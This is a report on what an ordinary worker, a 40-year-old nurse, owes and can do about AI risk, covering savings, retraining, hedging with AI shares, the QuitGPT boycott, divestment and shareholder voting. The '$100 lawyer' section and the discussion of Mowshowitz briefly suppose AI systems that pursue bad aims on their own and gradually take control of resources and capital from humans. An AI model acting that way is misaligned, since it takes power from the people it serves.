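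Equal sacrifice is a fairer measure of what wealthy people owe than an equal amount. Someone with $50 million who gives $50,000 to AI safety has given up a thousandth of his wealth. The same fraction of the nurse's retirement fund is $80, and losing it would probably bother her more. Wealth can also bring access to politicians, which lets a rich donor do more but is also a reason for restraint, since he could easily end up deciding for everyone else what counts as safe.

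It may seem unfair to ask more of people with useful skills, but they can prevent more harm for the same sacrifice, just as a doctor on a plane should answer a call for help that other passengers may ignore. Persson and Hedlund answer the objection differently, arguing that responsibility is a burden but also lets people shape what happens. This answer is weaker because it works better for a researcher who enjoys advising ministers than for one who would have to give up her weekends to read computer code.

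Employees of AI companies have more reason to act than anyone else who isn't in charge. They help create the risk, they often know things that outsiders don't, and their managers may listen to them. An engineer who sees a safety test fail should report it, and take it further if nobody acts on the report. A nurse has no similar duty to investigate the company, and she has more excuse than the engineer for not knowing about the risk.

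Not every employee has to resign. Someone who can get a dangerous release delayed may do more good by staying, though a high salary makes this easier to believe. An employee's duty also depends on her job. A researcher who decides when a model is safe to release owes much more than a worker in the company's canteen, who is in roughly the same position as the nurse.

Persson and Hedlund leave open whether people who work with AI also have a greater responsibility off duty, as citizens and consumers. These workers probably do, at least as citizens, because they understand things that most voters and legislators don't. An engineer who explains to her senator's staff how companies test their models is sharing knowledge that the nurse doesn't have. The engineer should also say whom she works for, so that the staff can judge her advice.

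The nurse has a small advantage because she knows how her hospital uses AI. She would notice if a program that predicts which patients will get worse kept missing the sickest ones, while few people who build such programs ever see them used on a night shift. Reporting the problem wouldn't prevent human extinction, but she has more influence over her hospital's use of AI than over any other part of AI, and her job already requires her to speak up when something endangers a patient.

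## Preparing through work, savings and investment

The nurse has some say over how her hospital uses AI, but far more over her own job, skills and savings. People who recommend personal adaptation want her to start there. If her retirement fund charges 1% a year and a nearly identical fund charges 0.1%, switching would take an evening and save her about $720 in the first year, whereas an evening of reading about AI policy might be worth ten cents to her household.

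Unlike a letter about an AI bill, the switch doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation. The nurse can check her balance to see whether it worked, but she will probably never learn whether a letter helped. Most preparations of this kind would be useful even if Kaplan were right and AI never threatened anyone, because savings and up-to-date skills also help in an ordinary recession.

Preparing also helps other people. The nurse has a duty to look after the three other people in her household. She knows their needs better than anyone in Congress, and she understands nursing much better than she understands AI policy. If most people with dependants prepared for a bad year, fewer families would need rescuing when one came.

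### Carrying on as normal

Even some people who expect the worst recommend a fairly ordinary life. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) considers it very likely that advanced AI would wipe out everything of value if people built it soon. He says many people put this possibility out of their minds and live as if it did not exist. "There are much worse options than this," he writes. These people miss chances to help themselves and the world, but they don't ruin their finances or sink into despair. They also avoid the harm people can do when they try to help. Mowshowitz thinks that people who take jobs in AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful.

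He compares ignorance with panic, so this is a weak defence of ignoring the risk. His warning about jobs in AI doesn't apply to a nurse who writes letters. He also wants people to try to improve humanity's chances if they can do it carefully. Still, he rates the danger far higher than most experts do, and he thinks changing the subject does a person less damage than overreacting.

He advises people to live a normal life and prepare for a normal future, because that future may well arrive. People who haven't planned for it grow more anxious as it approaches and find it harder to admit they were wrong.

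In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expects extremely capable AI, yet he saves for retirement and used past electricity prices to decide whether to buy solar panels. He thinks that in most futures with such AI, things go either very well or very badly, and his savings would make little difference if everyone were rich or dead. He therefore plans for the futures in which his plans matter. This reasoning holds for those extremes, but it gives little weight to a future in which the nurse loses her job to AI and still has a mortgage, which is where preparation would help her most.

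### Work and skills

Automation doesn't always hurt the workers whose tasks it takes over. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* gives the example of cash machines. As they spread, the number of tellers per bank branch fell from 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. It peaked in 2008, then fell as customers moved online.

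Something similar could happen to workers in general. The guide describes a model by the research group Epoch AI in which average wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s, when machines can do every task. If people remain necessary for even 1% of tasks, wages in the model rise indefinitely. Nobody knows which assumption is right. In both cases, 80,000 Hours advises people to learn skills that will become more valuable while automation is still partial.

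The guide recommends skills that AI lacks, that companies need in order to use AI, that produce things people want much more of, and that other people can't easily learn. Nursing fits these criteria well. Patients want someone in the room, people tend to want more health care as it improves, and training takes years. The guide lists nurses among the workers whose physical presence will probably remain necessary. Its case for long, messy office projects is now weaker, because it was based on AI being able to complete only about an hour's worth of software work, and newer systems can do much more.

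The employment figures so far are reassuring for someone of the nurse's age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, those where AI could help with or take over the most tasks.

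Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and they cut back in jobs where AI tends to replace human work, not in those where it assists.

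Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the first version of the study immediately and that economists at Google blamed interest rates. This is plausible, since companies often stop hiring when borrowing becomes expensive, which hurts first-time job seekers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. Interest rates also don't explain why hiring fell mainly where AI replaces human work.

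But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the divergence. They acknowledge that some of it began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and that it is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in Britain and the United States. A Brookings review describes research on AI and jobs as still at an early stage, which seems fair.

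The nurse is 40, so she is not in the age group that has lost employment so far. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment has grown in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitor shows it. However, the payroll records and the national surveys differ most in health care, education and public administration, so the study is less reliable about her field than about most others. She also can't use it to predict whether she will have a job in 2036.

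She has good reason to learn whatever AI tools her hospital introduces, and little reason to leave nursing. If a two-year course cost her $40,000 in fees and lost wages and led to a job paying $5,000 a year more, she would need eight years in the new job to break even. The course would therefore pay for itself only if AI didn't disrupt that job for the next ten years. A short course that cost $2,000 and raised her pay by $1,000 a year would pay for itself in two years. 80,000 Hours likewise advises against long training, and Mowshowitz points out that earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear were wrong.

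### Saving or spending

Someone who expects AI to bring either great wealth or extinction has less reason to save. Money put aside for 2050 is useless if she is dead by then, and if she is very rich by then, she would have benefited more from spending it now, while she is comparatively poor.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to work out what investors expect. If most people thought that advanced AI was close, then whether they hoped for it or feared it, they would save less and try to borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Economists often write the relationship as follows:

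*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and *g* is the rate of economic growth. *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die, and *σ* is how much they want to even out their spending between rich and poor years. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, which some people expect from advanced AI, gives 31%.

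The actual rate on 30-year loans to the American government was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were badly mistaken. That figure is too old to show what investors think now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought new goods as well as more of the old ones, people might want to save for the new ones. For example, someone who expected a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 would have a strong reason to save for it.

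Some evidence suggests that people plan differently depending on how long they expect to live. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Huntington's disease cuts life expectancy to around 60, and people who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues also cite a few studies in which people who thought nuclear war was more likely during the Cold War saved less. According to Mowshowitz, nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. The war didn't happen, and they still needed money for retirement.

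Whether the nurse should save less depends on whether an AI boom would enrich her or only other people. Suppose she puts aside $1,000 that will grow to $2,000 by the time she needs it. She thinks there is a 60% chance of ordinary growth, a 30% chance of an AI boom and a 10% chance of extinction. If the boom made everyone rich, the $2,000 might be worth only as much to her as $200 would be in an ordinary future. If the boom took her job and enriched other people, the $2,000 might be worth as much to her as $4,000 would be in an ordinary future.

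| Future | Probability | Value to her if the boom enriches everyone | Value to her if the boom costs her job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary growth | 60% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| AI boom | 30% | $200 | $4,000 |
| Extinction | 10% | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $1,260 | $2,400 |

If she were certain of ordinary growth, she would count on $2,000. Compared with that certainty, she has a reason to save less if a boom might enrich everyone and more if it might cost her her job, although the chance of extinction is the same in both cases.

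Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which a household's wealth when advanced AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards, which gives people an extra reason to build up wealth beforehand. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends large savings as protection against a collapse in wages. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what this report calls advanced AI.) Mowshowitz thinks people should save nearly as much as they otherwise would, because assets are useful in many futures besides a quiet retirement.

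### Whether capital will matter more

Capital means productive things such as factories, computers and software, which people own partly through shares. Until now, production has needed both capital and labour. A carpenter with two hands can't do much with a third hammer, so as hammers become plentiful, each one is worth less and the carpenter's hands are worth more. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that advanced AI and robots would change this. If a robot can pick up the third hammer, capital stays useful however much of it there is. Owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries, and Trammell and Patel think they would eventually receive nearly all of it.

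Money might also buy more than it does now. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded and had plenty of money to spend on it, but SpaceX overtook it, partly because even a billionaire can't easily hire the most talented and committed engineers. If the best engineer were an AI system, anyone who could afford the computers could run a thousand copies. Workers would lose bargaining power, because employers who no longer needed them could ignore a strike.

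In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that capital's share of income could rise substantially but doubts it would reach 100%. Wages would become negligible only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital kept growing forever without its returns falling too low to attract savers.

Albrecht points out that fast progress makes it harder for capital to grow endlessly, because last year's machines become obsolete. If savers want a return of 5% a year and a $100,000 machine loses 10% of its value annually, the machine has to earn $15,000 a year to be worth buying. If better models cut its value by 40% a year, it has to earn $45,000. Capital's share of income might therefore stop rising at 60% or 70%, and the nurse would still have a wage.

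In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he doubts that human property would survive in a world where machines did everything better than people. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up controlling the capital. If people somehow stayed in control, he thinks a very small tax would keep everyone in great comfort.

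If he is right, the nurse's shares would be decisive only in a fairly narrow range of futures, in which AI destroys most jobs, courts still protect her ownership, and governments don't support people who have no capital. This could happen, and a modest fund might then save her household from poverty. This possibility gives her a reason to save steadily, but little reason to organise her life around getting rich.

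Trammell and Patel suggest that someone who wants a large share of future wealth should start early and take unusually large risks, although they warn that "you will probably go bust". They offer this advice only to people who care about their place in the wealth distribution. It would be terrible advice for the nurse, who wants enough to live on.

### A hedge for $20,000

A hedge is an investment that pays off when something else goes wrong. The nurse could move $20,000 of her retirement savings from a broad fund, which owns shares in companies of every kind, to shares in AI companies. Whether owning them would be wrong is a separate question. The following amounts are invented to illustrate the hedge and are not financial advice. They assume that she loses her job in an AI boom and that a catastrophe would leave nobody to spend the money.

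| Future | Probability | $20,000 in AI shares becomes | $20,000 in the broad fund becomes | Difference from choosing AI shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary growth | 60% | $14,000 (× 0.7) | $30,000 (× 1.5) | −$16,000 |
| AI boom | 30% | $80,000 (× 4) | $50,000 (× 2.5) | +$30,000 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $32,400 (× 1.62) | $33,000 (× 1.65) | −$600 |

On average, the AI shares leave her $600 worse off. Fire insurance also costs the average homeowner more than it pays out, but people sensibly buy it because the money comes when they need it most. Similarly, the AI shares give her an extra $30,000 in the future where she loses her job and leave her with less in the future where she keeps it. The trade is worthwhile if a dollar is worth at least 7% more to her when she is out of work, which is true of most families.

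She shouldn't give much weight to the averages, because nobody can estimate the probabilities precisely enough. If the chance of a boom were 32% instead of 30%, and the chance of ordinary growth correspondingly lower, the AI shares would have the higher average. The shares are a hedge because they do well when her job does badly, but she has to be able to bear a $16,000 loss in the most likely future.

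The protection is also limited. If she takes home $5,000 a month, an extra $30,000 would replace six months of pay. If she withdrew it before age 59½, she would normally owe a 10% penalty as well as income tax. The hedge might give her time to find other work, but it wouldn't make up for decades of lost wages.

Neither investment pays her anything in a catastrophe. If she doubled its probability to 20% and reduced the other two scenarios in proportion, both average payoffs would fall by a ninth, so her choice between the investments would stay the same. Hedging all $80,000 wouldn't protect her from a catastrophe either. Savings can insure her against losing her income, and they might still be useful after a smaller disaster that left banks and courts working, but only prevention would help her against extinction.

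### Who can't prepare, and what happens if everyone does

Many people have nothing to hedge with. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, houses make up about half of what people own, and an ordinary house is unlikely to gain much value from an AI boom. The people who would suffer most from losing a job are therefore the least able to insure against it.

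The nurse, however, may already have a lot invested in AI. A broad American fund usually holds companies in proportion to their market value, so chip makers and large technology companies are among its biggest investments, which is why the broad fund in the table also does well in the boom. If she adds AI shares on top, she may be taking a bigger bet than she realises. She also can't easily invest in the young private companies that may grow fastest. Trammell and Patel say that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

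Retraining has a different weakness. It works best when few people do it. Imagine a town that needs 100 more electricians. If 50 office workers retrain, all of them find jobs, but if 1,000 do, 900 have wasted their time and the competition pushes down pay for the rest. This is one reason 80,000 Hours recommends skills that are hard to learn. It also says that even if people still want art made by humans, "not everyone can be an artist". Shares have the same weakness, because if everybody expects a boom and buys early, the price rises before the boom begins.

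Whether personal adaptation works therefore depends partly on what other people do, and it often works because they haven't done the same. The nurse can adapt before most people do, but not everyone can, so telling the whole country to become electricians would be bad advice. If AI destroyed millions of jobs at once, unemployment insurance and public support would help many people whom private preparation could not.

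### Preparing and helping to prevent a catastrophe

Defenders of personal adaptation can accept these limits but argue that it leaves time for civic effort. If the nurse spent three hours this year reviewing her savings and 30 learning her hospital's AI tools, she would still have 123 of her 156 free hours. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* suggests that people who can't change career now should donate, spread clear thinking about AI or prepare to switch later. They can do all of these while working an ordinary job.

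Preparation can even make it easier to help. An engineer with a year's expenses saved is freer to report a failed safety test or resign. Mowshowitz advises people to stay healthy and solvent in case they later get a chance to make a real difference.

This reply is right about hours and money, but preparing can still keep people from helping. After buying AI shares, the nurse may feel that she has dealt with the risks of AI, even though the shares address only the risk to her income. And if she waits to help until her family is secure, she may never start, because she could always make them a little more secure. She can guard against this by writing her first letter in the same month she reviews her savings.

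### How preparation goes wrong

The worst mistakes come from treating one forecast as certain. A person who expects the world to end might empty her pension and spend it. If the nurse withdrew all $80,000 this year, an $8,000 penalty and income tax of, say, 22% would leave her with $54,400. In the broad fund, the same money would become $120,000 under ordinary growth. She also gains nothing by acting early. Mowshowitz notes that someone in a real emergency can empty an American retirement account in about a week. Someone who can't say what she would live on at 70 is probably making this mistake.

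Borrowing to buy shares is more tempting because it can look profitable on average, but it can also carry a high chance of loss. Suppose the nurse borrows $20,000 to buy AI shares and must repay $30,000 in total. With the same invented odds as before, she gains $50,000 in the boom, loses $16,000 under ordinary growth and repays nothing in a catastrophe. On average she is $5,400 ahead, but she has a 60% chance of ending up $16,000 poorer. Even if the boom came, she might lose her job before the shares rose and have to sell them to keep up the loan payments.

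Todd and Mowshowitz differ somewhat on debt. Todd thinks long fixed-rate loans may benefit borrowers in an AI boom, while Mowshowitz advises against large debts other than a mortgage. He asks what a borrower will do if the loan falls due in 2033 and the world hasn't ended. A borrower who means to repay has to start preparing now, so the loan doesn't free her from planning for an ordinary future. Without a plan to repay, she is relying on a catastrophe to cancel her debt.

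Abandoning an education can do the most lasting damage, because the people most likely to consider it are young. A student who drops out of nursing school because AI will supposedly replace everyone by 2030 is relying on a forecast, which is a weaker basis for planning than a positive genetic test for Huntington's disease. The surveyed researchers' forecasts for full automation moved by more than half a century when the question changed slightly. The student has even more reason to be suspicious of his conclusion if all his friends share it. Mowshowitz describes an earlier episode in which dozens of people made drastic decisions about their lives, largely because those around them believed the same thing. The student could choose a shorter course, or learn to use AI while he finishes his current one, and he would still have a qualification if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

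## Using AI products and owning AI shares

The nurse doesn't build AI, but she may be helping to pay for it. Suppose she subscribes to a chatbot at home for $20 a month and has moved $20,000 into AI shares as a hedge against losing her job. If her money speeds up dangerous work, she is contributing to the risk. She may then have a reason to stop, which a colleague who neither uses AI nor owns AI shares would not have.

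### What one subscription pays for

Her subscription costs $240 a year. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), OpenAI has told investors that its annualised revenue for September (one month's sales multiplied by 12) was almost $50 billion. Her payments would be about one part in 208 million of that. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* gave a higher figure shortly before, which would make her share one part in 290 million. The figures differ mainly because OpenAI had tried to make its sales comparable with Anthropic's.

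A tiny share of an enormous harm can still be serious, so neither fraction shows that the subscription is harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's business this year raises the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. That is 800,000 deaths on average, and the nurse's equal share is about 0.004 of a death. If a life is worth $10 million, her $240 subscription does about $38,000 of expected harm.

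But the right measure, as with Parfit's miners, is how much less dangerous work OpenAI would do without her $240, not an equal share. Investors could easily replace that money. If they replaced 99.9% of it, the expected harm would be about $38 a year. Nobody knows the real proportion, so this calculation doesn't establish that she should cancel, but it does show that "I'm only one customer" is a poor defence.

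The effect of leaving a free service is even harder to work out. A commenter in the forum discussion *bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt* points out that a free user who leaves saves OpenAI the cost of answering her questions, but may also make investors trust the company less.

### The $100 lawyer

Purchases that make sense for each buyer can together produce an outcome none of them wants. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a person who can use an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes that the AI lawyer has bad aims and acts on its own, and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources pass to such systems. She cares about this, but her purchase would add very little to the problem, and she won't pay an extra $9,900 to avoid it.

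Suppose a million people face this choice, and each use of the AI lawyer does $20,000 of harm, spread evenly among them. A client who uses it saves $9,900 and bears two cents of the harm she causes. If all million use it, each saves $9,900 but suffers $20,000 of harm, so everyone is $10,100 worse off. A client who expects the others to use it anyway has even less reason to refuse.

This is a good argument for a rule that binds everybody, such as a limit on what AI lawyers may do without supervision, but a weaker one for blaming the client, especially if she is about to lose custody of her children and doesn't have $10,000. The nurse has less of an excuse, because she would suffer much less by cancelling her subscription. But her chatbot drafts letters and controls no resources, so if she adds to the danger, it is mainly by paying for it.

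### The boycott of ChatGPT

In late January 2026 a few dozen young, left-leaning activists started a campaign called QuitGPT. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, they objected to the $25 million that Greg Brockman and his wife had given to a group supporting Donald Trump, and to immigration authorities' use of a ChatGPT-based tool. About 17,000 people had signed up by mid-February.

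The campaign grew much faster after OpenAI agreed at the end of that month to supply the Pentagon, which had just had a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that QuitGPT soon claimed more than 2.5 million participants. That number includes people who only shared news of the boycott, and even if every participant had quit ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

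The boycott had a visible effect at first. Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The organisers, interviewed in *Raving Against the Machine*, claim a rise of almost 600%. But OpenAI (2026) reports that consumer use of ChatGPT kept growing that quarter, and the company's annualised revenue rose from $20 billion at the start of the year to almost $50 billion in September. Revenue might have risen further without the boycott, but nobody has measured by how much.

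One difficulty is that customers often stop paying AI companies. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, describes a study of American card payments up to April 2026, in which only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers were still paying a year later. Customers switched more often around the release of major new models. Someone who cancelled in March may therefore have been protesting or just preferred another chatbot.

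Researchers have had similar trouble with earlier boycotts. In 2003, Americans angry about France's opposition to the Iraq war called for a boycott of French wine. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that sales fell by 26% at the peak, but Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues found no effect once they allowed for the season and for French wine's long decline. A boycott can also lead its opponents to buy more. When people called for a boycott of Goya Foods in 2020 because its head had praised Trump, Trump's supporters bought so much of its food that sales rose by about 22%, then returned to normal within three weeks.

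Some boycotts succeed. In 2008 the sociologist Brayden King published a study of boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies gave in more often when the press covered the boycott heavily and when their sales or reputation were already falling. QuitGPT got plenty of coverage, but OpenAI's sales were growing fast, so it could lose some customers without much harm.

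The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* looks for a tipping point in a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. They got small groups to agree on a convention, then planted people who pushed for a different one. The groups usually switched once about a quarter of their members were pushing for the change. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. But the comparison is loose, since Centola's volunteers earned money by matching one another, and a ChatGPT user doesn't need her neighbours to use the same chatbot.

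QuitGPT was also mainly about politics and the military, not extinction. Many who left switched to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store. For someone worried about catastrophe, switching helps only if Anthropic is the safer developer. Cancelling every AI subscription would fit that worry better, but few people have tried it.

The nurse may have more influence through her hospital. Reuters reported in September that business sales had more than doubled since July and were driving OpenAI's growth. If the hospital pays $240 a year for each of 2,000 employees, its contract is worth $480,000 a year. A manager deciding whether to renew it might listen to a nurse who had seen the chatbot make mistakes.

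### Buying new shares and buying from another holder

A company receives money when it issues new shares, but when an investor buys existing shares on a stock exchange, the money goes to the seller. People who say that owning AI shares "funds AI" often overlook this difference.

When Anthropic went public, some buyers' money went to the company and some went to other shareholders. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each before trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued 956.35 million of the shares and existing holders sold another 23.65 million. So about $976 of every $1,000 that investors spent in the offering went to Anthropic, before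 bankers' fees. Someone who bought 100 shares at the first day's closing price of $97.17 paid $9,717 to another investor, and Anthropic received none of it.

Anthropic will probably spend much of the new money on making its AI more capable. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. But a buyer in the offering probably made little difference, because demand was strong enough for Anthropic to charge more than it had planned. If she hadn't bought her shares, someone else would have.

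### Whether selling shares hurts a company

Selling existing shares can still hurt a company indirectly. If enough investors sell, the price falls, and the company raises less money from each new share. A company that needs $1 billion must issue 10 million shares at $100 each, but about 10.1 million at $99. The lower price raises its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, so it may drop projects that would no longer earn that return.

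Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) explain in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that divestment usually has very little effect on a company's cost of capital. In their model, the effect depends on how much money ethical investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' returns follow the rest of the market. Ethical investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, and the shares they avoid move much like other shares, so other investors will buy them at a slightly lower price. Divestment at that level raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They think ethical investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices hardly moved when companies joined or left a well-known ethical index.

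*The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that this model assumes too many willing buyers. Index funds hold the whole market, so they don't buy more of a company's shares when ethical investors sell. That leaves fewer investors to buy the shares, and they want a bigger discount. The table converts the estimates into the extra return a company would have to offer each year on $1 billion of new capital.

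| Estimate | Rise in cost of capital | Extra cost per $1 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | 0.44 basis points | $44,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, few ethical investors and many active ones | 1–2 | $100,000–$200,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, more ethical investors and few active ones | 18–24 | $1.8–2.4 million |
| Cheng and colleagues, if ethical investors reach 30% | 41–49 | $4.1–4.9 million |

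Studies of real markets disagree even more. Cheng and colleagues cite one that found the divestment campaign against apartheid South Africa had only weak effects on share prices, and another that found alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares had to offer investors an extra return of 2.5 percentage points. They also calculate that divestment has more effect when the avoided companies share a risk that other companies don't, as polluters do with climate laws. AI companies probably share such a risk too, so a mass sale of their shares might have more effect than Berk and van Binsbergen's figure suggests. But if the nurse sold $20,000 of Anthropic shares, the sale would involve only one 75-millionth of the company.

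Campaigners often hope to shame a company more than to deprive it of money. In a 2013 Oxford report on fossil fuels, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury thought stigma threatened the companies more than the loss of investment did. A nurse who quietly changes her retirement account can't add to that stigma the way a university can by selling its shares publicly.

### What a small shareholder can do by voting

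Berk would rather investors kept their shares and voted. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, he argues that people who sell hand their influence to buyers who probably care less. Voting can work even for a small investor if larger shareholders agree. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board because large funds supported its candidates.

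Voting as a shareholder to influence the company wouldn't work at Anthropic. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote", and adds that any four of the founders can decide how to use the special share. This protects the company equally from investors who want it to cut corners on safety and those who want it to be more careful.

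Votes at other companies can at least embarrass managers. In 2024 about 37% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal that the company report on its use of AI, though the proposal failed and wouldn't have been binding. The nurse owns most of her shares through a fund, so the fund's managers usually vote on her behalf. Some funds let their investors choose a voting policy, and she could check in a few minutes whether hers does.

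### Index funds after the flotation

Many people will soon own Anthropic shares through index funds without deciding to. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* expected the company to join the Russell 1000 after 11 December and the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and funds that track those indexes generally have to buy its shares. Joining the S&P 500 will take at least a year, because the index's rules require profits that Anthropic hasn't yet made, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq*.

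The amounts are small at first because most indexes count only freely tradable shares, which make up about 6% of Anthropic, or $90 billion. If the whole American stock market is worth $75 trillion and the nurse kept all $80,000 in a fund that tracked it, she would own about $96 of Anthropic. That could grow to as much as $1,600 once the other holders are free to sell. She probably already owned a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which each have a stake worth over $100 billion.

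The funds will mostly buy from other investors, so the nurse's $96 won't pay for any computers. The prospect of their buying may have helped Anthropic slightly, because investors in the offering knew that index funds would want the shares later. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

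People who object can use direct indexing. MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* explains that this lets an investor own the shares in an index individually and leave some out. If this cost an extra 0.3% a year, the nurse would pay $240 annually to avoid owning $96 of Anthropic. She would do better to keep the fund and give the $240 to a cause she believes in.

### Profiting from a wrong

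Even if the nurse's shares do nothing to help AI companies, it may be wrong for her to profit from them. "Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others" (2014), by the philosophers Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, defends the idea that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong because they benefited from it, even if they took no part. If a thief leaves a stolen bicycle in the nurse's garage as a present, she has to return it to its owner, although she has done nothing wrong.

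But some benefits seem to create no such duty. If vandals wreck a café, the innocent café next door may keep what it earns from the extra customers. To explain the difference, Barry and David Wiens argued in 2016 that an innocent beneficiary owes the victims something special only if accepting or keeping the benefit sustains the harm. The bicycle's owner goes without it as long as the nurse keeps it, but the wrecked café doesn't stay closed because its neighbour keeps the extra earnings.

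On this account, the nurse can probably keep her gains. If AI companies wrong people by endangering them without their consent, those people would be in just as much danger if she sold her shares or gave up her profit. Her case would differ if her shares gave the companies money or political support that kept the danger going, which is more plausible for a large early investor than for someone with $96 in an index fund.

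The argument applies better to wrongs with identifiable victims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If a company refused to pay in such a case, its shareholders would have a reason to press for payment, because part of their profit would have come at the authors' expense.

### Whether a stake changes what people believe

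Owning AI shares might also make the nurse a worse judge of the risk. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a motorcycle accident and offered them a bonus for accurately predicting how much a judge had awarded. One person in each pair then bargained for the injured man and the other for the driver he was suing. When people knew their side before reading, the injured man's bargainers predicted about $18,500 more than their opponents. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $7,000.

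The nurse can protect her judgment by writing down her estimate of the danger before she buys any shares. If she already owns some, she can ask how much a law slowing AI would cost her. A law that halved the value of her $20,000 in AI shares would cost her $10,000, or two months' pay, which could easily affect how she reads the news. The same law would cut her $96 of Anthropic by $48.

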